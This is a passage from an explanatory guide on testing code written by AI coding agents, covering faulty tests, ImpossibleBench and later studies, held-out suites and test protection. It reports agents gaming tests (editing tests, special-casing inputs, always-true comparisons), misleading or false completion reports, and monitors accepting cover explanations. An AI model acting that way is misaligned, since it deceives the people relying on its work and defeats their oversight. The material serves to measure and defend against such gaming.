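With SWE-Bench Pro's rates, c is 0.76 and f is 0.085. If the agent is right half the time, a program that fails the tests has a 21% chance of being correct. If the agent is right 80% of the time, that chance rises to 51%, so a failure is slightly more likely to come from a faulty test than from a faulty program. With DeepSWE's rates, the chance would be only 4%. As agents improve, a growing share of the failures they see will come from faulty tests, unless the tests improve too.

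In a METR study, maintainers reviewed failing patches and found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. This seems to conflict with the other evidence, but maintainers also reject code for poor style, and the models in that study were older and more often wrong. A test can also be flawed even when the patch it rejects is wrong.

### ImpossibleBench: how 2025 models reacted

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured what agents do when tests contradict the specification. It used tests from existing benchmarks, which a model altered in two ways. In the "one-off" version, the model changed a single expected value, such as from 2 to 3. In the "conflicting" version, it repeated an existing check with a different expected value, so that the tests contradicted each other. Each version has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 single-function, competition-style problems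 from LiveCodeBench.

An agent could pass an altered task only by violating the specification or tampering with the tests, so the researchers call the pass rate the cheating rate. To ensure this for the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any task that the original human fix or an empty patch could pass. They told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop if they found a flawed one. Agents could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed.

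GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The agents passed by editing tests, special-casing test inputs, making comparisons always evaluate to true, or returning different answers to repeated calls.

Among the SWE-bench tasks, agents cheated more on those that were easier in their original form, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap between the two benchmarks. The reason may be that a contradiction is easier to notice when the specification and the tests are together in one short prompt.

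Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions:

| Change | Altered tasks | Effect on the cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench, conflicting | GPT-5 from 92% to 1%, o3 from over 85% to 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench, conflicting | GPT-5 from 66% to 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% |
| Hidden tests | SWE-bench | Close to zero |
| Read-only tests | SWE-bench | Lower, above all for Claude Opus 4.1 |
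| Several submissions instead of one | SWE-bench, conflicting | Average of all models from 33% to 38% |
| An option to stop and flag the task | SWE-bench, conflicting | GPT-5 from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, little change for Claude Opus 4.1 |

The agents' loosest instructions were to follow the specification and pass all tests. The strictest were to look critically at the tests, to stop and explain any that were flawed, and not to shape the code around them. The wording made no significant difference to how many unaltered problems the agents solved.

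Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only did not lower those scores, but it stopped only the agents that cheated by editing the tests. Allowing repeated submissions raised the honest pass rate on unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%, so the extra attempts helped about as much as they harmed.

The option to stop and flag let the agent submit a fixed phrase to request human intervention and end the run. The instructions had already told agents to stop when they found a flawed test, but the program that ran them kept returning failures and prompting them to try again. The new option let them follow the instruction, which probably explains much of its effect on OpenAI's models. It did little harm on unaltered tasks. It is unclear why it had so little effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

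The cheating rate counts both harmful and helpful violations. One altered scikit-learn test wrongly asserted that two references to the same class were different objects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 broke the rule against editing tests by reversing the assertion, but the new assertion was right, and the model explained the change in a comment. Editing tests accounted for more than 79% of the Claude models' cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) warns that inconsistent tests can lead agents to make repairs that they openly disclose, and that obviously impossible tasks can leave an agent unsure what is expected of it.

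Other violations were harder to excuse and to spot. The instructions for one task were to stop Django's MySQL code from using an outdated option name, but the altered test required the outdated name to take precedence. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and described the code's behavior as backward compatibility. A second model checking the transcript for cheating accepted this explanation. Monitors like this one caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

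### What 2026 models do

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment on newer models with 20 small Python tasks. Each had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted it. For example, a function had to ignore case and punctuation when it looked for palindromes, but one test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agent was to follow the specification and leave the test file alone. It also read that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts:

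| Model | Cheated | Edited the test file | Cheated and explained the conflict clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The two Claude models reported the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 attempts. In 97% of the attempts in which the other five models cheated, their reasoning showed that they had recognised the conflict. They edited the test file in only 27 of those 467 attempts, so protecting the file would have stopped few of them.

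These models differed in what they told the user. Kimi usually broke the specification and said so, which lets the user undo the change. In one task, Gemini kept a correct algorithm but added a line that returned the wrong answer for the test's exact input, then reported that all tests passed. GPT-5.6 often mentioned the special case it had added, but in terms that hid the problem. After it made a temperature converter return 210 instead of 212 degrees Fahrenheit for boiling water, it described this as the suite's "explicit 100°C calibration expectation".

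Ozer and Nti then added an instruction telling the agent that the specification takes priority, that it should leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, and that such a report was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts, and in 279 the agent left the test failing and reported it. Under matching conditions without the instruction, the five models that cheated had done so 88% of the time.

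The original task gave agents two goals without ranking them. Much of the behavior classed as cheating was therefore a bad guess about what the user wanted, though that doesn't excuse a misleading report. Clear instructions mattered more than threats or criticism. Among the three models that cheated in the main study, a history of repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown had no effect.

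The perfect result may not carry over to large projects. In ImpossibleBench, strict wording also nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on small problems, but GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. The problem persists in at least one newer model: Biyani and Dvijotham report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of altered SWE-bench tasks. A general appeal to honesty also works less well than a specific rule. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" or asked the agent to do its own work on tasks with planted answers, cheating often fell substantially but did not stop.

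Agents also misreport the outcome of impossible tasks. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* cites a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

### Writing tests that leave the rest free

The simplest way to avoid false failures is to assert only what the specification requires. The over-strict test of `split(100, 0)` should check for `ValueError` and ignore the message, unless another program reads that message. A payment test should check the stored amounts and ignore the order of function calls, unless the specification requires a certain order, for example if the bank must approve a payment before the receipt prints.

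A test's author should be able to point, for each assertion, to the sentence in the specification that a failing program would violate. *TestSuiteBench* uses a similar rule to determine why generated tests fail on a correct program. A model must quote the sentence that shows the test's expectation doesn't follow from the specification before it can attribute the failure to the test. If no sentence addresses the behaviour, the failure is attributed to a gap in the specification. Tests that require exact incidental values count as faulty.

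OpenAI's two audits show that these faults are easy to confuse. OpenAI blamed overly wide tests in the first audit, because they checked behaviour the prompt didn't mention, and incomplete prompts in the second. Both are the same mismatch between prompt and tests, and the right fix depends on what the user wants. If SymPy's users need all three bugs fixed, someone should extend the description to cover them. Otherwise, someone should delete the extra tests.

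It helps to write the reason into the test:

```python
def test_larger_shares_come_first():
    # Specification: "the larger ones come first"
    assert split(100, 3) == [34, 33, 33]
```

If someone later changes the expected value to [33, 33, 34] by mistake, the test's name and comment will contradict it, which gives an agent grounds to question the value. If the test didn't state a reason, the agent would have only the expected value to go on. This advice is based on common sense rather than an experiment, but following it adds only one line per test.

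### Rules for a disputed test

The agent also needs to know what to do when it finds a conflict. Based on the experiments above, a project's instructions could include something like this:

```text
If a test contradicts the specification, follow the specification.
Do not edit the test or add code just to satisfy it. Leave it failing,
describe the conflict in DISPUTES.md, and continue with the other work.
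Finishing with a disputed test is acceptable.
```

The last line matters because agents otherwise have good reason to treat a failing test as unfinished work. The surrounding tools must also let the agent stop while a test is failing. A script that keeps an agent working until every test passes, like the one that Claude Code users can add, puts the agent in the same position as ImpossibleBench's agents, which had no way to stop. The script should let the agent finish if each remaining failure has an entry in the disputes file, but the change should not be merged until a person has settled each dispute.

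In a useful entry, the agent names the test, quotes the relevant sentence of the specification, and gives the result it thinks is right. For the mistyped test, the entry takes three lines, and the person who wrote the specification can settle the disagreement in under a minute.

Some projects need a more detailed rule than "follow the specification", because a regression test may record a decision made after a customer complained, long after the specification was last updated. In these projects, the team should rank its sources, for example by putting recent written decisions above the original specification and both above the tests. If the ranking doesn't resolve the conflict, the agent should leave the existing behaviour alone and ask.

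### When the agent is wrong about the test

An agent that is allowed to dispute tests will sometimes dispute good ones. In *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, Zilberfeld (2026) counted seven times in a single build when an agent declared a test wrong and rewrote it. Some of those verdicts may have been justified. For example, one test meant to recreate a timing fault never triggered it. But Zilberfeld points out that a failed run proves only that something is wrong. Blaming the test is the agent's opinion, which might be different on another day.

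Biyani and Dvijotham measured how reliable such opinions are. They showed GPT-5.6 Sol the description, code and tests of SWE-bench tasks and took the majority of five verdicts. It missed 39.8% of the tasks with an altered test, and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unaltered ones. That sounds like a low rate of false alarms, but most tasks in a well-kept project have sound tests. For 1,000 tasks, those rates give:

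| Tasks with a faulty test | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 23 | 21% |
| 300 | 181 | 16 | 92% |

Nearly all of the agent's complaints about tests would be justified in a suite as faulty as SWE-Bench Pro's, but in a good suite about four out of five would be mistaken. The real proportion of mistaken complaints could be even higher, because an agent whose new program has just failed a test has a reason to blame the test rather than its own code.

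The main argument for letting the agent report a test but not edit it is that a mistaken report wastes only a few minutes of somebody's time, while a mistaken edit removes a working check, quite possibly the one that had just caught a bug. The next section covers how to enforce this restriction.

For disputes that matter, teams can get stronger evidence from a formal proof. In Biyani and Dvijotham's system, SpecGuard, one agent writes a formal version of the intended behaviour without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests. The proof checker Lean then verifies that no program can satisfy both. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard missed 8.1% of the tasks altered to contain a conflict, reached no verdict on another 34.9%, and wrongly flagged 6.0% of the sound tasks. A team that held back both the flagged tasks and those without a verdict would catch about 92% of the conflicts but delay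 24% of the sound tasks.

Lean's proof covers only the translations, which may be wrong. The researchers checked 60 of the proven conflicts by hand and found that the translations were faithful in 52. On 22 real test conflicts from GitHub projects, the system found nine, missed one and reached no verdict on the other twelve.

Most teams can get part of the benefit more simply, by giving a second agent the specification and the disputed call, `split(100, 3)`, without the code, the test or the first agent's argument, and asking for the right result. If the second agent also answers [34, 33, 33], the complaint deserves attention. If its answer matches neither the first agent's nor the test's, the specification is probably unclear, and the person who set the task should clarify it before anyone changes the test or the code.

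## Which tests the agent may see and change

An agent that can't edit the tests can still fit its program to the ones it sees. Visible tests, whose results the agent can use while it works, help it learn what the user wants. The team runs held-out tests on finished work, so the agent can't fit its program to them. This makes them a better measure of the program, but they can't guide the agent as it works. Most projects need both kinds, and rules about who may change them.

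### How much an agent learns from examples

Hiding every test would be a mistake. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests lowered scores on the unaltered tasks, and when Ma and colleagues left agents without browser tests, the agents delivered incomplete libraries.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied the number of examples. In their benchmark, a coding agent builds another agent for one job, such as translating scientific PDFs. The coding agent gets written requirements and a few visible cases, and can submit versions for scoring on those cases as it works. The researchers then freeze the finished agent and run it on held-out cases.

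On the PDF task, agents with no visible cases scored 0 out of 100 on the held-out cases. They averaged 34.3 with two visible cases and 33.2 with four. On a second task, turning documents into slides, they averaged 4.2 with no visible cases, 33.5 with two and 15.2 with four. Each average covers only three builds, so the drop from 33.5 to 15.2 may be chance. The written requirements were the same throughout, so the large gains came from the first two visible cases. Adding two more brought no measurable gain.

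An agent can also tailor its work to tests it knows little about. In the study by Ma and colleagues, agents saw only the tests' names and results. Before writing any code, one Claude agent planned to match its demo pages to those names exactly.

### Above 90 on the examples, 9.9 on unseen tests

In October 2026, *AgentSWE* also reported that runs scoring 90 or more on the visible cases averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. Each of the ten tasks asks for a complete new agent and has two visible cases and six held-out ones. Five models attempted each task once, and eleven of the 50 runs scored at least 90 on the visible cases. The held-out average for all 50 runs was 11.2, so a high visible score was no sign of better work.

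The 9.9 is a partial-credit score, not a pass rate. A model grades each case, and serious violations cap the score. Overfitting explains only part of the gap. One of the eleven runs had hard-coded its two visible cases, but 157 of the 270 held-out executions that the researchers traced produced no valid result, nearly always because the program stopped with an error or ran out of time. A program that handles two documents and crashes on the third may be fragile rather than overfitted. The held-out cases also covered written requirements that the two visible examples left out.

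Five other tasks allow a cleaner comparison because the researchers drew the visible and held-out cases from the same pool. The agents improved an existing program, and the versions with the best visible scores gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the held-out ones. Part of the 13.1-point gain is luck, since each run chose its best version using only 10 to 50 visible cases. But Wang and colleagues also found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs. Two DeepSeek models, for example, wrote code that used keywords to match tasks to prepared instructions for the kinds of task they had seen. Their scores rose by 8 and 59 points on the visible cases, and each fell by about 15 on the held-out ones.

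Extra running time didn't remove the gap. When another model rebuilt all ten new agents with 2.5 times as long for each case, the average was 70.3 on the visible cases and 31.5 on the held-out ones. With an instruction to write more cases and run the program on them, the PDF score rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the normal variation between builds, and the average for slides hardly changed. The programs in this benchmark are unusually hard to test because they rely on a language model and may behave differently each time, so ordinary software would probably show a smaller gap.

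### A working split

The visible tests should include at least one example of each written requirement, so that the agent doesn't have to guess what a sentence means. The held-out tests should add no new requirement. They check the same sentences with other inputs and in other combinations:

| Requirement | Visible test | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Shares differ by at most one cent, larger ones first | `split(100, 3)` gives [34, 33, 33] | `split(1003, 4)` gives [251, 251, 251, 250] |
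| Refuse fewer than one person | `split(100, 0)` raises `ValueError` | `split(100, -2)` raises `ValueError` |
| A tip raises the bill | 10% on 9,000 cents makes 9,900 | 15% on 8,000 cents makes 9,200 |
| Guests share the tip | 9,000 cents plus 10%, three people: 3,300 each | 8,000 cents plus 15%, seven people: two pay 1,315, five pay 1,314 |

The last row has a combination of features in both columns. SpecBench showed how often combinations fail when the visible tests cover only single features, so the agent should see at least one test of a combination.

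The specification does not define what a bill of minus 100 cents means, so a test of that case belongs in neither the visible nor the held-out set until someone decides. A test held out before then would reject some programs that follow the specification.

The PDF task in *AgentSWE* has the same kind of split on a larger scale. One visible case requires a Chinese translation of a four-page English document whose third page is a scan. A held-out case requires a Japanese translation of a two-column paper with a paragraph that continues from page 2 to page 3. The inputs have little in common, but the written requirements, such as recovering the reading order and translating faithfully, cover both.

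When finished work fails a held-out test, the team can start by telling the agent only which requirement failed and letting it look for the fault, but the agent may still not fix it. In eight of ten runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro extended an existing product, feedback during development had named a requirement that the delivered version still violated on the held-out cases. If the team has to reveal the input and the expected result, it should move that test to the visible suite as a regression test and write a new held-out test for the same requirement.

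### How a held-out suite wears out

Even a yes or no answer reveals something about the held-out tests. In *SWE-AGI* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build programs from specifications, an agent can submit its work to a private test suite repeatedly until it passes. The agent never sees the tests, but each answer helps it choose the next version. There is a mathematical limit to how much harm this repeated testing can do.

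Take one program that works in some unknown share of real uses. The team draws n of those uses at random, turns them into tests, and records the share that pass. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that this measured share is off by more than e:

P(error > e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

Now take k programs, all fixed before anyone runs the tests. The chance of an error larger than e for at least one of them is at most k times as large, or 2k exp(−2ne²). If the team accepts a probability d of being wrong, it can set this expression equal to d and solve for e:

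e = √(ln(2k/d) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − d, the measured pass rates of all k programs are then within e of their true rates. With 100 tests and d = 0.05, e is 14 percentage points for one program and 20 points for a hundred. Testing many programs reduces accuracy only slightly, as long as the results don't influence which programs get written.

An agent that receives results breaks that condition, because it writes its second program after learning how the first one did. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) points out that Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly. But if the agent learns about the tests only through yes-or-no answers, we can count the programs it could have reached. One answer leads to one of two next programs, two answers lead to one of four, and q answers lead to one of 2^q. Someone who could predict the agent perfectly could have listed all of these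 programs before the first test, so the formula holds with k = 2^q. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this argument.

For q = 100, the formula gives 60 points. Even a perfect score on the suite then guarantees only that the program works in about 40% of real uses. The team would need almost 2,000 tests to get back to 14 points.

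More detailed feedback wears out the suite faster, because it leads to more possible programs. For a suite of 100 tests:

| What the agent has learned | Possible programs | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 14 points |
| 10 yes-or-no answers | 2^10 | 23 points |
| 100 yes-or-no answers, at most three of them yes | 166,751 | 28 points |
| 10 scores, each from 0 to 100 | 101^10 | 50 points |
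| 100 yes-or-no answers | 2^100 | 60 points |
| One list with the result of every test | 2^100 | 60 points |

The last row matters most in practice, because an agent can learn as much from one ordinary test report, which lists a pass or fail for each test, as from a hundred separate verdicts.

### Answers that give away less

In the third row, the agent also gets 100 answers, but nearly all are no. There are far fewer ways to place three yeses among 100 answers than to fill in all 100 freely, so the error stays much smaller. Several methods for reusing a held-out set rely on this.

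Blum and Hardt designed a public leaderboard for machine learning contests that shows a new score only if a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In the worst case, the leaderboard's error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with the square root.

One method by Dwork and colleagues compares each score on the held-out data with the score on the data the analyst can see. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they aren't, the method returns the held-out score with random noise added. A software team could do something similar by reporting only whether the held-out pass rate is close to the visible one.

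*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Its method returns only one decision per round, to accept one of the proposed changes or reject them all, and requires stronger evidence as the rounds go on. In the experiment, a small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds to a program that classifies forest land. Up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted were not real improvements, compared with 0% for the new method, and its final programs were practically as good as the best from the other methods. However, the held-out set had at least 2,000 items, and a suite of 100 tests would rarely provide enough evidence to accept a small improvement.

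If a rule or a reference program supplies the expected results, the team can avoid the problem by generating new inputs for each run, as a property-based test does without a fixed random seed.

### How fast suites wear out in practice

The formula gives a worst case for tests drawn at random from real uses. People instead choose inputs likely to cause trouble, such as zero people or uneven bills, so the pass rate doesn't estimate the share of real uses that work, and the percentages above don't apply. But the number of possible programs doesn't depend on how people choose tests, so repeated answers still give an agent more opportunity to fit the tests.

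Machine learning researchers have reused test sets for years with less overfitting than theory allows. They had reported hundreds of results on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), and the best models still did well on newly collected images. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on the new images, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images.

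Evidence is mixed on how much Kaggle contestants overfit to the public leaderboard. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that final rankings often revealed significant overfitting, but *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a later study of about a hundred contests that found little. The later study is better evidence because it covered many contests systematically, while the earlier claim rests on a few examples.

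In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop machine learning models for eight datasets. A description of at most 32 tokens was usually enough for a fresh agent to match the result, and a description that short can hold little about the peculiarities of the test data. In a second experiment, agents that were told only whether each new model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. This suggests that a team with a held-out suite may be able to give its agents vague feedback without making their results much worse.

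The mild results depended on what the agents could see. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the test examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the score was inflated by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Software test suites are also far smaller than these datasets. For 100 yes-or-no answers, the formula gives a loss of less than three points of accuracy on 50,000 images, but 60 points on 100 tests.

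It seems sensible for the team to run the held-out suite only when the agent submits its work as finished, give the agent only as much detail about the results as it needs, and count the runs. After many runs, or after revealing several failures to the agent, the team should write new held-out tests. Customer bug reports are a good source.

### StrongDM's scenarios

StrongDM often keeps its scenarios, which run through a user's whole task, outside the codebase. McCarthy says one reason is that an agent can rewrite a test stored with the code to match that code. Willison compares this to testing by an outside quality team.

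A language model judges each scenario, because much of StrongDM's software contains agents and doesn't behave the same way every time. The team summarises the verdicts as *satisfaction*, the share of observed runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. For the restaurant, a scenario might have three guests add a tip, split the bill and pay by card. The team would run it many times and report how often everything worked.

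All this is the account of StrongDM itself, which has belonged to the security company Delinea since March 2026. The company has published no measurements of how well satisfaction predicts faults in real use. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that a model judge may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. Storing the scenarios elsewhere would not remove those shared blind spots.

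The scenarios may also become less useful as tests the more they are used. McCarthy writes that specifications and scenarios together "drive" the agents until the software converges, which suggests that scenario results guide the work. If so, the scenarios are visible tests in the sense used here, even if no agent ever reads one, and a team that runs thousands of them an hour gives the agents many of the answers. It would need a second set whose results never guide the agents. *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), a later guide from a member of the team, includes validation "outside the agent's claims" among its steps.

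### Held-out tests and model judges

A model can also judge the code by reading it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared this with held-out tests for detecting test gaming. The researchers gave Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. The researchers had removed 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, to run afterwards. The judge saw only the problem and the finished program, and people reviewed whatever the judge or the tests flagged.

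On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as the judge missed no known case of gaming and raised one false alarm. The held-out tests were less accurate. Across all the problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven of these gamed the tests, three used a shortcut that works only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three more of Claude's shortcut programs passed every test, including the held-out ones. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests added very little to what the judge found.

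That conclusion is about whether the agent gamed the tests. A team that wants to release software also needs to know whether the program is wrong, so catching the four honest failures was useful. The judge may also be slightly less accurate than its record suggests, because people checked only some of the programs that nothing had flagged.

Large systems differ from these contest problems in ways that favour held-out tests. The held-out tests in *EvilGenie* were chosen at random from an existing set, so they resembled the visible ones and weren't designed to combine features. A contest solution is also easy to judge by reading, because it fits in one short file next to a complete statement of the task. In ImpossibleBench, monitors caught far less cheating in real projects than in contest problems, and Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on large codebases. Their models date from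 2025, and newer judges are probably better. But even a good judge may not notice that two features fail together when their code is thousands of lines apart, while a test can reveal the failure by running both.

Held-out tests also cost less to run than a judge, and text in the code that might sway a judge doesn't affect their results. A team can run the tests first and have a judge read only the programs that pass.

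### Changes to the tests

Neither kind of test helps much if the agent can change it unnoticed. Banning all changes is impractical, since agents should add tests for new features, and some old tests become wrong when requirements change. A workable rule is to let the agent add tests freely but require separate approval before it edits or deletes an existing one. Someone who knows the requirement behind the test should approve the change, which should be in its own pull request so that reviewers don't miss it among hundreds of lines of new code.

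Most code-hosting services can enforce this. On GitHub, a team can list protected paths in a file called `CODEOWNERS` and have the service refuse any merge that changes them without the named group's approval:

```text
/tests/               @restaurant/test-owners
/.github/             @restaurant/test-owners
```

The second line covers the settings that decide which tests run, and the list of owners if it is stored there. The service can't use a file's path to distinguish a new test from an edited one, so the team should give the agent a separate folder for new tests.

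Before approving an agent's edit to the tests, the reviewer can run the old tests on the new code. Each failure shows a behaviour that the new code changes, and someone should be able to name the decision behind that change. If nobody can, the agent may have changed the test to fit its code.

Automatic alerts help with edits that a reviewer would easily overlook:

| Change | What triggers the alert | A possible good reason |
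|---|---|---|
| Deleted test | The suite has fewer tests than before | The team has removed the feature |
| Skipped test | More tests report "skipped" | An outside service is unavailable |
| Loosened test | An edit removes an assertion, accepts a wider range of results or raises a time limit | The old test was too strict |

An agent can weaken a test without changing the number of tests or assertions, for example by replacing a check for an exact list of shares with a check that the list isn't empty. A drop in the mutation score can expose such an edit if the code being tested hasn't changed.

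When an alert shows that an agent has changed or deleted test files, the team should investigate before assuming that it cheated, because many such changes are harmless. In *EvilGenie*, Gemini deleted the test files in five runs, but only after its program had passed, apparently treating them as temporary files to clean up. In another run, it removed a time limit from the test script, although its program was correct. In all six runs, the program would still have passed if a team had restored the original files and rerun the tests.

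That rerun should be routine. Before anyone accepts the work, an automatic job does the following:

1. It starts a fresh machine or container that the agent has never used.
2. It fetches the approved tests, test settings and list of libraries from the protected copy.
3. It adds the product code from the agent's change, and nothing else.
4. It runs the visible and held-out tests and stores the results where the agent can't write.

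For the third step, the team has to define which folders count as product code. If the agent's change needs a new library or setting, that part waits for approval, as an edited test does. The team must also keep the held-out tests out of everything the agent can read, including old versions of the project and the logs of earlier runs.

The benchmarks have similar safeguards. In *AgentSWE*, the held-out inputs, scoring rules and passwords never enter the coding agent's workspace. The evaluation also records the finished work and its software environment, and checks that neither has changed before it accepts a result. Bertran and colleagues likewise blocked access to the test data by technical means instead of relying on instructions in the prompt.

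Acceptance of the work should depend on this final run, not on the agent's closing message. In *AgentSWE*, Wang and colleagues compared 61 closing messages with the records of the runs. In nine of the messages, the agent claimed to have finished, but the records contradicted it. Every message in which the agent admitted partial failure was consistent with the records.

Protecting test files doesn't stop an agent from special-casing the visible tests. The final run can catch that only if its held-out tests use inputs the agent hasn't seen.

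## Running the suite: output, speed, flaky tests and regressions

An agent may run the visible tests dozens of times before the final run, which decides whether a team accepts the work. How much the agent learns from those earlier runs depends on what the tests print, how long they take, and whether they always give the same result for the same code.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes how he handled these choices for Anthropic's compiler, which later turned out to accept invalid programs. Sixteen agents worked for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000, and wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can compile the Linux kernel. Whenever a session ended, a loop started another in a fresh container, with no memory of earlier sessions and nobody to answer questions. The agents had to work out what to do next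 from the tests and their predecessors' notes, so Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment around them.

### A few lines of output and a searchable log

Carlini's test program prints a few lines at most and writes everything else to a log file. A model can attend to only so much text at once, and thousands of lines of test output would crowd out the task. Each error in the log has the word ERROR and the reason on the same line, because agents search logs with `grep`, which by default prints only the matching lines. The program also computes totals so that the agent doesn't have to count failures itself.

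For the bill splitter, the whole output of a run might be:

```text
412 passed, 1 failed, 0 skipped in 41 s
ERROR test_split_rules: shares must add up to the bill; split(1, 2) gave [0, 0]
Full log: logs/run-187.txt
```

Carlini gives reasons for these choices but didn't compare them with a noisier set-up. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence from 1,200 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the agent and model, the agent repeated a test without having changed its fix in 50% to 83% of tasks. Sometimes the output was cut off or ambiguous, so the agent reran the test to see what had happened. Other causes were not knowing the project's test command and going back over the same diagnosis without making progress. In one Django task, Claude Code ran the same test eight times in the same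 wrong way and kept getting the same module error.

These repeats wasted little, at most 5.4% of a task's cost. Hu and colleagues then gave the agents seven general rules, including learning how the project runs its tests, saving the output, and rerunning a test only after a change or new evidence. Repeats fell by 5% to 39% in six of eight settings and rose in the other two, but these counts are noisy.

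Short output can therefore backfire if it drops the part the agent needs. *WatchPoint* (2026), a system for web development, filters browser test output by removing colour codes, collapsing repeated messages, deleting lines that refer to the testing tool's own code, and then cutting the rest to 3,000 characters. This typically leaves 5 to 15 lines per failing test, with the expected and actual values and the line of the test that failed. Keeping the full log on disk, as Carlini does, lets the agent look up anything the filter removed without rerunning the tests.

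### How much a failure message should reveal

A message can reveal more or less about the same fault. These four all describe the `split` function that drops leftover cents:

| Message | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "1 test failed" | Something is wrong |
| "`split(1, 2)`: expected [1, 0], got [0, 0]" | The right answer for one bill |
| "Shares must add up to the bill; `split(1, 2)` gave [0, 0]" | The broken rule and a small input that breaks it |
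| The same, plus "`total // n` was 0" | A value from inside the function |

*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) quantifies how little an agent learns from a bare pass or fail result. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 equally likely edits would fix a program. Finding it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. If the agent tries one edit and learns only whether the test passed, it gains 0.011 bits on average, because the test almost always fails. The actual output can provide more information, and a *trace*, a record of the values the program computed along the way, can provide at least as much as the output. But a model may not manage to use the information that is available in principle.

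To see whether models use test feedback, Adnan and Kuhn collected tasks that four Qwen2.5 models had failed to repair in five attempts. They gave each model either a trace of the first failing test, with up to five more repair attempts, or six fresh starts without feedback. On practical Python tasks, the models repaired 299 of 1,014 with the trace and 227 with fresh starts. (The paper's abstract gives 26.7% for the trace, but these counts come to 29.5%.) On competition problems, they solved 22 of 449 with the trace and 29 with fresh starts, a difference that may be due to chance. Failures on these problems more often came from a wrong method than from a small mistake, and some came from hidden tests that returned only a verdict. Showing the traces of all failing tests produced fewer repairs than showing one, and took more compute. The Qwen models date from 2024, and newer ones may use such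 feedback differently.

The PGS experiments by He, Chen and colleagues, described earlier, measured the benefit of naming the broken rule and of giving a short failing input. But input length mattered much less on the real projects in SWE-bench, where the shortest inputs raised the share of solved tasks by 3.7 percentage points and the longest by 3.2.

The other half of the usual advice is that a bare expected value invites special-casing. This is plausible, since each expected value can become a row in a lookup table, but it still rests mainly on reasoning. He, Chen and colleagues counted successful repairs but not special cases.

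The closest experiment is in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025), where models revised their fixes until they passed a generated test. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could see the test, 22 fixes passed it after revision, but 14 of those failed the benchmark's real tests. When the model was told only whether the test passed, 8 of 14 failed the real tests. For GPT-4o, the figures were 13 of 22 and 11 of 16. Hiding the test had no clear benefit in these small samples, and the failures include ordinary mistakes as well as code that special-cased the generated test.

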